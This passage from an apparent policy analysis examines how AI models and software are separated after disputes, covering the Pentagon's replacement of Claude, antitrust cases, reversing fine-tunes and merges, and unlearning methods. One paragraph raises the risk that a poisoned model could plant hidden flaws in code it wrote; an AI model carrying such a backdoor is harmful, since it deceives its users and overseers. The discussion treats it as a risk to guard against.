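Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar also credited Palantir's commercial growth to its customers' ability to choose and switch models. He therefore has a commercial interest in saying the replacement was easy, though it is also plausible that a product sold for this ability makes switching easy.

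Users who spoke to Reuters in March were more pessimistic. One official said that staff were using programs like Excel to do some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets. An IT contractor called Claude the best model and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These users had reason to object, since they had invested time in Claude and would have to do the work of replacing it. But Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster.

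These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The complaints date from the first weeks, when some people had lost Claude and had no good substitute, while Sankar and Michael described Maven after the replacement models had arrived. Michael was also comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with a Claude model that the department may not have upgraded since the dispute began, so users could have preferred the replacement even if they had lost weeks of work because of the removal. Separating the effect of the removal from the effect of the newer models would require figures on the time and errors per task before and after the switch, and neither Palantir nor the department appears to have released any.

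In September, an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, which didn't allow users to build agents or connect a model to their email. The difference was mostly in the scaffold, and putting Claude on the same platform would not have removed it.

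### What stays behind

Technically, this is the easiest kind of model separation, because Claude's weights never mixed with anything that belonged to the department. Military software sent text to the model and received text back. Once the host deletes the model files, no trace of the weights remains in the customer's systems, so no unlearning is necessary. An inspector can check this by searching for the files and watching where the software sends its requests, which is far simpler than testing whether unlearning has worked on a fine-tuned model. The separation also did not require restoring a business. Anthropic lost customers and some of its reputation, but it had kept its staff, its code and its own copy of the weights throughout.

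The department kept what Claude had produced. Claude's summaries of intelligence reports remain in the files, where analysts can use them in later reports, and the programs it wrote still run. Someone could also use the saved answers to distil some of Claude's abilities into another model.

It was unclear for months whether the order covered any of this. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed by four trade groups in April, complained that companies had no clear guidance for products containing "Anthropic-assisted work product" and might have to re-engineer them. The groups' members would have had to pay for that, so the groups had a reason to stress the burden. According to Wiley, government lawyers in the California case had said that the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a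 general licence, to write software for a national security system. If so, code that Claude had already written could presumably stay. But the parallel designation came under a different law, whose regulations cover anything a contractor uses in performing the contract.

Removing Claude's code as well would have been a far bigger job. Programmers edit what a model gives them and mix it with their own work, so unless they kept careful records, nobody can pick out Claude's lines in a large program. Whether the job would have been worth doing depends on what the department feared. If it feared that Anthropic might cut off or restrict the model in the middle of an operation, replacing the model was enough, because old code poses no such threat. But Michael had also warned in March that a rogue developer could "poison the model". If that was a serious risk, the programs a poisoned model had already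 written would be a concern too, because a hidden flaw in them would remain after the model was removed. The remedy would be to review all the code for flaws, whether a person or a model had written it.

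## What do forced separations of ordinary software show?

The Pentagon could give up Claude without taking a program apart, because the model and the software around it had always been separate. Competition authorities often have a harder job, because the product they want a company to sell may share code, servers, data and staff with products the company will keep. The owner tends to say that separation is impossible, or at least impractical, and a court has to decide whether to believe it. In each of four prominent cases, over a web browser, a network-management tool, a video feed and an advertising exchange, the owner kept the disputed software.

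### How companies split software

Suppose a company has to sell off a photo-editing program that uses the same login system, storage and image-processing library as its other products. Copying the program's code takes minutes, but most of the work is in separating or replacing the shared systems it depends on.

Because the seller's other products still need the shared library, the seller normally gives the buyer a copy and a permanent licence. If other companies own parts of the code, the buyer needs their permission too. Engineers then look for every call the program makes to the seller's internal services. The buyer has to build or rent a replacement for each service and move customers onto it without locking them out. Dividing the customer records is easy for people who used only the photo editor but awkward for those with one account across several products. The buyer also needs some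 of the original engineers, because engineers rarely document why they wrote the code the way they did.

The separation can take much longer than signing the sale, so the seller usually agrees to keep running the shared services for a fixed period and to help with faults. Lawyers call these transitional services. The time limit matters because the buyer may depend on a competitor, which has little reason to serve it well.

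### Internet Explorer and Windows

The best-known dispute over whether software could be separated was about Microsoft's browser. In December 1997, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to stop requiring computer manufacturers to take Internet Explorer in order to license Windows 95. Microsoft said the browser was part of the operating system. It offered manufacturers either a two-year-old version of Windows or a current version that lacked the browser's files and would not work. Jackson said in court that Microsoft's own uninstall tool had removed the browser in less than 90 seconds and that Windows still ran.

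Both claims could be right because they involved removing different things. The uninstall tool removed the browser's icon and the usual ways of opening it, while Microsoft's version also lacked files that other parts of Windows used. An appeals court lifted the order in June 1998, but by then the government had brought a much broader case.

At that trial, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten presented a program that stopped people from browsing the web with Internet Explorer on Windows 98 but left the shared files in place. Microsoft played a video meant to show the program harming Windows, but the government's lawyers established that the footage did not come from a single test on one computer. Jackson accepted Felten's evidence in his findings of November 1999.

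The final judgment, in November 2002, required less separation than Felten had demonstrated. Microsoft had to let manufacturers and users hide the browser but could leave its code in place, and an appeals court approved this in 2004. In the terms used above for AI systems, this was closer to cutting access than to removal. A committee of three software experts with access to the source code monitored compliance until the judgment expired in 2011. The judgment came five years after the government's first filing, and by then Netscape, the main rival browser, had lost most of its users.

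Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 but kept the browser's page-display engine in Windows because some businesses still have websites that need it. It has promised to support that use until at least 2029. So the claim that other things depended on the code was true, even though it did not justify forcing the browser on everyone.

### HPE and Juniper's Mist software

In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks, a rival maker of wireless networks for large organisations, for $14 billion. Juniper's product Mist includes AI software that monitors a network, detects when service falls below a set standard and looks for the cause. Juniper had bought Mist's maker in 2019 and used Mist to raise its North American market share from 1.7% to 10.7% in five years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting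 Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026).

The Justice Department sued to block the purchase in January 2025. Its antitrust staff later proposed that HPE sell the whole Mist business, including the source code, and perhaps license back what it needed. HPE replied that a broad divestiture "wasn't feasible" for technical, operational and financial reasons. The court recognised that HPE had an interest in saying this, but noted that the states opposing the eventual settlement had not meaningfully contested it. No independent engineer seems to have tested the claim.

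HPE then bypassed the antitrust staff and settled with senior officials in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amended Proposed Final Judgment* requires HPE to sell Instant On, a networking business aimed mainly at smaller firms. The buyer gets Instant On's contracts, data, research files and trademark, along with permanent licences to intellectual property that HPE also uses elsewhere. For Mist, HPE only has to auction a permanent, non-exclusive licence to part of the source code. The winner can ask for up to 30 of Juniper's engineers and 25 of its sales staff, and HPE must give them financial incentives to move. The winner can also buy 12 months of transitional services, extendable by up to six months, including bug fixes and help with fitting the code into its own products.

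HPE will give up the Instant On business when it sells it. After the Mist auction, HPE will still have all the code it had before, and a competitor will have some of it too. Copying can therefore help to create a competitor, but it doesn't stop the original holder from using the technology.

A copy can also be worth much less than the original. The State Attorneys General's *Motion for Hold Separate Order* (2025) points out that the parties expected the Mist licence to raise only $8 million. Aanjhan Ranganathan, an expert for the states, said the software needed 12 to 24 months of past network data for reliable analysis, which the licence did not include. But Bob Friday, HPE's chief AI officer, said one to four weeks of data was enough. The states also said the licence left out Mist's user interface, its automatic repairs and its assistant, Marvis. HPE called Marvis a marketing label for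 several functions and said the licence covered the relevant ones.

The court sided with HPE on most of this, relying largely on Friday's declaration. An experiment could have settled the argument about data by testing whether an outside team, given the licensed code and four weeks of records, could find faults as well as Mist does. That would have been far easier than checking whether a company has lost a capability, because the team would only have had to show that something works.

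HPE had to arrange the sale and the licence within 180 days of the first filing of the settlement or five days of notice of the court's approval, whichever was later. The court approved the settlement on 12 August 2026, more than 13 months after it was reached, and was still referring to an "eventual licensee". HPE must send the department monthly affidavits, and if it misses the deadline, the court can appoint a trustee to do the selling.

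Meanwhile, the two companies have kept merging. *It's final! Judge says HPE's Juniper acquisition is complete* (Cooney, 2026) quotes a statement in which HPE described itself as "an integrated organization." By late October, HPE was building its own and Juniper's management products on a common AI foundation under the Marvis name, according to Narcisi (2026) in the trade publication CRN. A court that wanted to separate Mist from HPE now would have to separate that foundation as well.

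### TikTok's recommendation algorithm

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The next month the two companies told a federal appeals court that the required sale was impossible commercially, technologically and legally. They said this was partly because new engineers would need years to learn the millions of lines of code.

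The deal closed in January 2026, 21 months after the law passed and a year after the law's original deadline, which President Trump had repeatedly declined to enforce. The new American joint venture licenses ByteDance's algorithm and will retrain it on data from US users, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Built In describes the plan as copying the algorithm. This avoided much of the technical problem, because ByteDance did not have to hand over its only copy of anything and the venture did not have to write its own algorithm. ByteDance also keeps just under 20% of the venture, according to Fortune (2026), and TikTok's global organisation still manages e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States, according to Chain Store Age.

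According to a company memo described in Axios' *TikTok signs deal for U.S. unit after yearslong saga* (2025), the retraining was meant to keep the American feed "free from outside manipulation". That depends on whether ByteDance can still influence what Americans see, so letting it keep its algorithm did not necessarily defeat the purpose.

The answer depends partly on what "retrain" means. A recommendation system has code that turns a person's viewing history into inputs, and weights that turn those inputs into predictions, such as how likely the person is to finish a video. If the venture's engineers start with random weights, ByteDance's earlier training has no direct effect on the new ones. If they continue training ByteDance's weights on American data, a preference that ByteDance trained into them could survive. The companies don't seem to have said publicly which they are doing.

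Even retraining the model from scratch would leave the system's design in place. If the code boosts videos about some subject after the model makes its predictions, new weights would not change that, so someone also has to read the code. The venture is to review the code continuously with help from Oracle, which will also store the algorithm in its American cloud and audit compliance with the security terms. Oracle knows the system well, but it owns 15% of the venture it will audit, and no audit of the retraining appears to be public.

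TikTok had already offered some of these safeguards under an earlier plan, Project Texas, in which it would store American data domestically with Oracle as a partner and let US officials examine its code. Congress passed the law anyway. Fortune identifies ownership as the main difference this time. The purchase may therefore have changed control of the company more than it changed the technical separation.

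### Google's advertising exchange

Google's exchange, AdX, takes bids from advertisers while a web page loads. Its ad server for publishers, DFP, then chooses which ad appears. In one example from U.S. Department of Justice slides, AdX bids $1.01 for a space and an advertiser with a direct deal offers $1.05. DFP's "final auction logic" picks the winner, so Google, which owns both products, could favour its own exchange. In April 2025 a federal court found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for both products and tied the products together, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) recounts in its proposed judgment.

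The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the final auction logic as open-source code and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. At the remedies trial, Judge Leonie Brinkema lost patience with arguments she had already heard. She asked for Google employees and experts who could tell her whether the products could be separated, according to AdExchanger.

Moving AdX would mean rebuilding it on computers and internal services that Google does not run, while it continued to handle live auctions. Estimating that work requires detailed knowledge of the existing system. In its post-trial brief, Google stressed that the plaintiffs' lead technical expert had admitted that Google's engineers understood the products better than he did. The same would be true of almost any outside expert, so the admission is weak evidence that a move was impossible. A court still has a problem, because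 the people best able to estimate the work are employees of the company that doesn't want to do it.

Documents written before a dispute can be better evidence than either side's testimony, because nobody wrote them to persuade the judge. Google had studied a sale of AdX in an internal exercise called Project Sunday, which reportedly found it feasible. A sale could still take years even if it is feasible.

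Brinkema rejected all three of the department's proposals on 2 September 2026, in a two-page order that gave no reasons, according to PPC Land. She adopted most of the proposed rules on Google's conduct instead. Her full opinion was not public at the time. Her comments at trial suggest that she worried more about time and disruption than about technical feasibility. According to AdExchanger's *Google Won’t Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business*, she pointed out that small publishers use DFP for free and that a new owner of AdX could cause problems of its own. She also said that rules on conduct could take effect during an appeal, whereas a sale "would most likely not be as easily enforceable", according to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire*.

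The Justice Department had argued that a sale was cleaner and that nobody could trust Google to follow rules on its conduct. A sale does require less supervision, because most of the checking ends once a buyer is running AdX on its own systems, whereas somebody has to watch Google's conduct for as long as the rules last.

### Why authorities prefer to keep the businesses apart

Separation gets harder as integration continues, so competition authorities try to stop the integration while they review a merger. A hold-separate order does this without blocking the purchase, and it can cover all or part of the acquired company. In their motion, the State Attorneys General cite a 1988 appeals court ruling that unwinding a completed merger "would present mammoth obstacles". The same court warned that a buyer's access to confidential information could cause immediate and irreparable harm. Managers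 who learned a rival's prices would still know them after a court ordered the companies to separate.

HPE's purchase of Juniper shows how much the effect of a hold-separate order depends on when it starts and what it covers. The order took effect on 30 June 2025, two days before the purchase closed, but it protected only Instant On, which by one expert's estimate had 0.1% of the market at issue. HPE was free to combine the rest of its business with Juniper's, including Mist.

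The states asked for a much wider order in November. They wanted HPE to report within seven days on its integration of Juniper so far and then stop the integration. HPE would also have had to build firewalls to keep confidential information from being shared, let Juniper's own managers run Juniper, keep it competitive and preserve its employees' pay.

Judge Casey Pitts denied the states' request for a hold-separate order in January 2026. He objected that the order would cover both companies' entire operations, far beyond the wireless market, according to MLex's *HPE-Juniper judge explains denying states’ bid for hold separate order* (2026). He also found that the alleged harms had "almost certainly already occurred" and that the states had not identified any specific further harm likely to occur before he ruled on the settlement. At the hearing, he had said there was no evidence that an order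 was needed, according to Bloomberg Law's *HPE-Juniper Integration Allowed as Judge Reviews Settlement* (2026). He approved the settlement more than seven months after denying the order, which left plenty of time for further integration.

### What an order would have to cover for AI

The states' terms would be a good start for the purchase of an AI company, but they were written for a business whose main assets stay where they are unless somebody moves them. An AI company's knowledge can enter the buyer's models through a training run that leaves every original file in place. An order would therefore need some additions:

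| Ordinary term | Addition for AI |
|---|---|
| Stop integration | No training on the acquired firm's data, logs or model outputs, and no merging of its weights or adapters |
| Preserve the business | Saved checkpoints of both companies' models, with their training records, and continued access to outside models and computing |
| Build a firewall | One controlled route to the acquired firm's systems, with a log of every request and answer |
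| Report on integration | A list of the datasets, models and products that the firm's material has already reached |
| Keep management separate | No shared engineering teams for models or scaffolds |

The ban on training has to cover more than copying the acquired firm's files. The buyer could have its own model write 100,000 answers, use the firm's agent to grade them, and train on the ones with the highest grades. The training data would contain none of the firm's text, but the agent's grades would still have shaped the buyer's weights. The same problem arises if the buyer uses the agent to filter data or to choose between versions of a model. A ban on any training influenced by the firm's data or systems would cover these cases.

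The buyer should save its checkpoints before it gets access to anything from the firm, so that it has a version that the firm's material cannot have influenced through the deal. It could give an outside monitor a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The buyer then couldn't quietly replace a checkpoint later. Storing the checkpoints costs little. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, though saving everything needed to resume training exactly takes several times more.

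The access log matters because distillation can work with as few as 1,000 examples, so a leak that would look trivial in an ordinary merger could be important here. An investigator could use the log to see how many answers left the firm and who received them, though not to prove that nobody copied answers by hand. Meta connected Manus to its own products while China was reviewing the purchase, and such a log would have resolved many of the remaining questions about what Meta kept.

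### The cost of waiting

The main objection is that this delays integration that may turn out to be lawful. The buyer has paid for technology it can't fully use, and customers wait for improvements. Employees of the acquired firm may also leave if they don't know who they will work for in a year.

The states replied that private financial losses must give way to the public interest in competition, and that a merger that makes economic sense now should still make sense later. The second argument, which they took from a 2001 appeals court decision about baby food, is weaker for AI. Manus replaced its scaffold less than a year after Meta bought the company, and a model that is valuable today may be ordinary by the time a long case ends. The review of the HPE settlement took more than 13 months, and a buyer that could not use an acquired model for that long might lose much of what it had paid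 for.

A better reply is to narrow the order. While the authority decides, the buyer could sell the firm's product, call it through the logged route and combine payroll and office leases, since all of those are fairly easy to reverse. It would have to wait before training on the firm's logs or merging its weights. If the authority approves the deal, the buyer can still train on the logs and has lost some months. If the authority blocks it, nobody has to work out how to remove the firm's knowledge from the buyer's models. Pitts's complaint about the breadth of the states' order would also be much weaker against a ban on a few kinds of training. But the ban would still need a deadline, because even a narrow delay becomes expensive if the review takes too long.

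## Can fine-tuning or a weight merge be reversed?

A ban on training helps only if it takes effect before the buyer changes its model. After that, the buyer can sometimes reverse the change exactly, depending on which files it kept and how much it has trained the model since.

### Adapters

The easiest change to reverse is an adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known kind in *LoRA*. A layer of a neural network stores its weights in a matrix $W$, which is a grid of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$. The layer then uses

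$$W' = W + BA$$

A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, a size found in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, together they have about 98,000. For GPT-3 as a whole, an adapter of this kind took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model.

The buyer can remove an adapter that is still in its own file. If engineers have added the adapter into $W$ to make the model run faster, they can recover the original weights by subtracting the adapter's update, $BA$, from the merged weights, $W'$. If the buyer trained the adapter only on an acquired firm's logs, removing it leaves a base model that was never trained on those logs, which fully meets the removal standard for the model's weights. If the adapter was also trained on the buyer's own data, the buyer loses the benefit of that data too.

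Rounding makes the subtraction slightly inexact. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.504. If a weight is 0.5 and the adapter adds 0.001, the merged weight rounds back to 0.5. Subtracting 0.001 then gives 0.499, which rounds to 0.498 because the format's values are closer together below 0.5. Errors this small probably have little effect on what the model does, but the file would no longer match a fingerprint of the original. The simple solution is to keep a copy of $W$ and reload it.

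### Subtracting one part of a merge

A buyer that fine-tunes all the weights doesn't get a separate adapter file, but it can calculate the equivalent. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

A company can fine-tune copies of the same base on different tasks and then merge them by adding up their task vectors. Each has a coefficient λ that sets its strength:

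$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_1\tau_1 + \lambda_2\tau_2 + \dots + \lambda_n\tau_n$$

When Ilharco and colleagues merged pairs of image-recognition tasks, the merged models kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average. With all eight tasks, the best merge kept 91.2%.

If $\tau_2$ came from the acquired firm, the buyer can subtract $\lambda_2\tau_2$ to get the sum of the other parts, which gives the weights they would have produced without it. This works even if the tasks interfered with each other, because the buyer doesn't need to predict how the remaining parts will behave together. The tasks may well have interfered. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that adding task vectors works best when they are nearly at right angles, and that combined parts can produce behaviour that neither had alone.

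But companies often choose the merge coefficients by testing the merged model, so the firm's task vector may have influenced how heavily the buyer weighted its own. To get the merge it would have made without the firm, the buyer has to choose the coefficients again.

It also needs $\tau_2$ itself. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) save storage by discarding the task vectors and retraining one when somebody asks for its removal. The retrained vector is exact only if they use the original data, the same random choices, and the same hardware and software. Here too, deleting the firm's logs too early makes removal harder.

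More sophisticated merging methods can make subtraction impossible. TIES-merging, for example, adds up the models' updates to each weight to choose a direction, positive or negative, then averages only the updates in that direction. Suppose three models would change a weight by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. The total is negative, so the method discards the +0.3 and changes the weight by −0.2. If the third model is later removed, the total of the other two is positive, so the correct change is +0.3. Subtracting the third model's share can't produce that result, because the merge discarded the +0.3.

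Even a method designed to be reversible can have a version of this problem. *Modular Delta Merging with Orthogonal Constraints* (2025) removes from each new task vector any part that overlaps with earlier ones, so that the owner can later subtract one without affecting the rest. In a model with two weights, for example, the firm's vector might be (1, 0) and the buyer's later vector (1, 1), which the method would trim to (0, 1). Subtracting the firm's vector would then leave (0, 1), but the buyer would have had (1, 1) if the firm's vector had never been there. The firm's data would still affect the model because it determined what the method cut from the buyer's vector.

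Plain addition avoids these problems and lets a model be removed with little computation. Kuo and colleagues merged models fine-tuned separately on the posts of 500 Twitter users, then compared how much training it would take to remove the users one at a time with and without merging. With merging, they had to retrain 499 single-user models in total. Retraining one shared model after every request would have taken about 125,000 rounds of single-user training.

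However, merging many models this way can make the result nearly useless. In one test, a merge of models trained on 200 fictional authors was no better than the base model at answering questions about those authors. One solution is to fix a random direction for each weight before training, let each task move the weight only in that direction, and save a mask that marks the weights each task used. On 100 medical papers, this raised the score from 37.4 to 80.7. Each mask takes up 1/32 of the space of a full model, and the system has to know which mask a request needs.

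### When training has continued

This assumes that the model has not changed since the merge. If the buyer has kept training it, the saved vector may no longer describe the difference the firm made.

A model with a single weight $w$ is enough to show why. Suppose further training tries to lower the loss, a measure of error, given by

$$L(w) = \frac{(w^2 - 1)^2}{4}$$

The loss is zero at −1 and +1, with a hump between them at 0. Training moves the weight against the slope, $w^3 - w$. If the steps are small, the weight ends at +1 when it starts above 0 and at −1 when it starts below 0.

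The base weight is 0. The buyer's own update is −0.1 and the update from the firm it acquired is +0.3, so the merged model starts at 0.2. The slope of the loss there is −0.192, so training raises the weight until it reaches +1. A court then orders the buyer to remove the acquired update. The buyer subtracts 0.3 and gets 0.7, where the slope is −0.357, so any further training takes the weight back to +1. If the buyer had never acquired the firm, its model would have started at −0.1, where the slope is +0.099, and training would have taken the weight to −1.

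The acquired update initially made a difference of 0.3, which later training increased to 2. The buyer could not learn this from the saved file. It would have to repeat the later training from −0.1 to find out.

Later training can also erase a difference. If the buyer's own update had been +0.1, its weight would have ended at +1 with or without the firm, and there would be nothing to remove. The same happens whenever the loss has one lowest point and training reaches it. But a large network has many sets of weights that fit its training data about equally well, so the set that training reaches can depend on the starting weights.

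Yu and colleagues studied how the order of training affects later attempts to remove data. In one proof, two copies of a simple linear model with more weights than it needs are trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Each copy is then trained to do worse on the data being removed, and their predictions move apart exponentially as this continues. In the language-model experiments, the data to be removed taught the model to refuse harmful requests. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one common removal method, the log-probability of refusals fell by 14.9 if this data had come first in fine-tuning, but only by 2.9 if it had come last. The most recent training was usually the hardest to remove this way, although it's the easiest to undo with a saved checkpoint.

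### Going back to a checkpoint

Restoring a checkpoint saved before the acquired data arrived returns the weights exactly to their earlier state. This works however the buyer used the data, and even if nobody understands what it did to the model. But it also removes everything else the model has learned since, including unrelated skills, corrections and safety training. A buyer that merged the firm's weights in January and restores the earlier checkpoint in October loses nine months of work.

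The acquirer can restart from a checkpoint saved before the firm's data was used and repeat the later training without that data. In the one-weight example, this means starting again from −0.1, which correctly leads to −1. Achille and colleagues note that restarting from a checkpoint is especially useful if the data most likely to need removal comes near the end of training. An acquired firm's data often comes late at first, since it can't arrive before the deal, but the amount of training to repeat grows with every further month of training.

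*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) showed that training can be repeated exactly, down to the last bit. The system records which examples went into each small batch, along with the random seed and the size of the training step. To delete some examples, it goes back to a checkpoint from before any of them appeared and replays the training from the log. It replaces each deleted example with a dummy that has no effect on the weights, so that the remaining examples keep their positions. With a random 5% of the examples removed, all of the roughly 2.8 billion weights in a Pythia model matched those from a separate run that had left out the same examples.

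The experiments used a single graphics processor, and reproducing every calculation would be harder across the thousands that a large company uses. The developer must also have kept the log from the start, so the method does not work on a model trained without one.

Replay takes more compute when the data to be removed is scattered through the training run. If training uses each example once and one example at a random position must be removed, the developer has to replay half the run on average. With 99 such examples, the earliest comes about 1% of the way through on average, so the developer has to replay 99%. An acquired firm's logs are therefore easier to remove if the buyer added them in one block than if it mixed them throughout the training data.

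Replay can also bring the firm's influence back. If the buyer used the merged model to write training examples in March and trained on them in April, those examples reflect what the model learned from the firm. Leaving out only the original logs would not remove that influence, so the buyer would also have to replace the examples.

Sometimes there is no clean checkpoint to go back to. The buyer may have deleted its old ones or used the firm's data from the start of training. Or the acquired asset may be the base model itself, in which case every checkpoint of the buyer's version contains it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that nobody has an efficient way to calculate what one example did to a network's weights, so a developer that hasn't saved the earlier state can't work backwards to it and has to retrain from the beginning.

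### Training on separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed preparing for deletion before training starts. Their method, SISA, divides the data into separate shards, trains a different model on each in isolation, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. Each record is used to train only one model, so deleting a record requires retraining only that model. Each model also trains on its shard in slices, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each one, so retraining can start just before the slice that contained the record.

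Suppose a company has $N$ = 1,000,000 records in $S$ = 20 equal shards. Without counting the savings from slices, removing one record means retraining one model on the other 49,999 records in its shard, about 5% of a full retraining. If $K$ records at random positions have to go at once, the expected number of records to retrain on is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^K\right) - K$$

The term $(1 - 1/S)^K$ is the chance that none of the $K$ records is in a given shard. It shrinks quickly as $K$ grows:

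| What has to go | Records to retrain on | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 record | 49,999 | 5% |
| 20 random records | about 641,000 | 64% |
| 60 random records | about 954,000 | 95% |
| An acquired dataset of 100,000 records, spread over all 20 shards | 900,000 | 100% |
| The same dataset, kept in two shards of its own | 0 | 0% |

Ordinary sharding doesn't help a company remove a whole acquired dataset that it spread evenly across the shards, because all 20 models were trained on some of it and must be retrained. If the company had kept the dataset in two shards that held nothing else, it could delete those two models and combine the votes of the other 18.

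Achille and colleagues warn that the two models might not perform well in that case. One firm's debugging logs are narrow training data, and combining several models trained on such narrow data can give much worse results than training one model on everything. The company also has to make this choice before training, when it may not expect anyone to demand the data back.

The measured speedups were modest even for individual records. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues removed 8 records from a model of shopping data 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 records from a model that reads house numbers 2.45 times faster. Both models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, removing 39 records was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images for which the correct answer was among the model's top five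 guesses fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a pretrained base model greatly reduced such accuracy losses. But the system still has to run the model for every shard to answer each question, which designs with removable experts try to avoid.

### Estimating the part to subtract

A buyer that has no saved task vector and can't afford to replay its training can still try to estimate what to subtract. In an early example, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments, calculated the task vector and subtracted it from the original GPT-2, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. The same method reduced an image model's average accuracy on eight tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

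These results show impressive suppression, but not removal. Subtracting the effect of the extra fine-tuning from original models that had never had it pushed their performance below where it started. A buyer who did this to a model that was mediocre at debugging before the deal could end up with one that was terrible at it.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, get a better estimate by fine-tuning an old, clean checkpoint on the unwanted data and measuring how its weights change. They then subtract a multiple of that change from the latest model. This keeps the later training, and it often did better than existing unlearning methods, including task vectors calculated from the latest model. It worked even when the checkpoint came from hundreds of billions of tokens before the unwanted data. But the method is still a subtraction, like taking 0.3 from the weight that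 had reached +1, so it can't be exact if later training turned a small difference into a large one.

In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) tried to find the unwanted part inside the finished model. For each layer, their method finds the few directions in which most of the signals from the unwanted examples lie. It then subtracts the part of the weights that acts on those directions, subtracting less where the retained examples also use them.

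They tested it on image classifiers that had to forget a group of related classes, such as five kinds of tree. They measured how closely the edited model matched a retrained one on the forgotten images, the retained images and new images, then multiplied the three results, so a perfect match scores 1. On CIFAR-100 images, starting from a pre-trained model, their method averaged 0.985 and took about eight seconds. Simply fine-tuning on the unwanted classes and subtracting the task vector scored 0.858, mainly because it also damaged the model's ability to recognise other things.

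After the edit, the model behaved much more like the retrained one, but its weights were no closer to the retrained model's. Two models retrained separately from scratch also had very different weights, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

The method did much worse when the unwanted images weren't a whole category. Tang and colleagues used it to make a model forget half of the pictures of each kind of tree and keep the other half, but the model got worse at both halves. Methods that train the model on wrong labels protected the half it was supposed to keep, but didn't make it forget enough of the other. When the researchers chose the images to forget at random, none of the methods they tested reproduced the effect of retraining.

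Removing an acquired firm's logs is probably more like removing half the tree pictures than removing a whole category, because the buyer's model may have learned to debug code partly from the firm's logs and partly from the buyer's own. If language models behave like these image classifiers, an edit strong enough to remove what the model learned from the firm's logs would also damage what it learned from the buyer's, and a weaker edit would leave some of the firm's contribution.

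## Can knowledge be removed from a model after training?

To subtract an acquired firm's contribution from a model, a buyer first has to work out which part of the weights that contribution accounts for. Unlearning methods skip that step and train the model further to do badly on the material to be removed. They take much less computing than retraining from scratch and often stop the unwanted behaviour. However, the behaviour usually returns after a little more training, which shows that much of the underlying knowledge was still there. The approach that has come closest to removal in experiments copies the rest of the model's behaviour into new weights. At full strength, it takes more than half as much computing as retraining.

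### Training a model to forget

Most unlearning methods look for weights $\theta$ that minimise a sum of two losses, as Xu and colleagues set out:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta)$$

$L_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so keeping it low protects the model's other skills. $L_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set. The two coefficients λ set how much each loss counts. Some methods also penalize moving far from the original weights, but the main difference between methods is their choice of $L_f$.

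**Gradient difference** uses the ordinary loss, with a minus sign for the forget set. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples from the forget set and another from the retain set, then adjusts the weights so that the loss rises on the first and falls on the second. If the forget set were the acquired firm's debugging logs, the model would become less likely to choose the actions that the firm's agent chose. The algorithm can change any weight in the network, and the objective doesn't require it to change the weights that store the knowledge, as long as those actions become improbable.

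The loss on an example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. It grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so training keeps pushing long after the answer has disappeared. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call methods of this kind notoriously unstable at scale and warn that they often damage unrelated abilities. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the damage by weakening the push as it succeeds. Write $r$ for the answer's current probability divided by its original one. NPO multiplies the push by

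$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

With β = 1, this factor starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was originally.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** works inside the network. As a model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. RMU picks a layer and minimises

$$\|h_f - c\,u\|^2 + \|h_r - h_r^{\text{original}}\|^2$$

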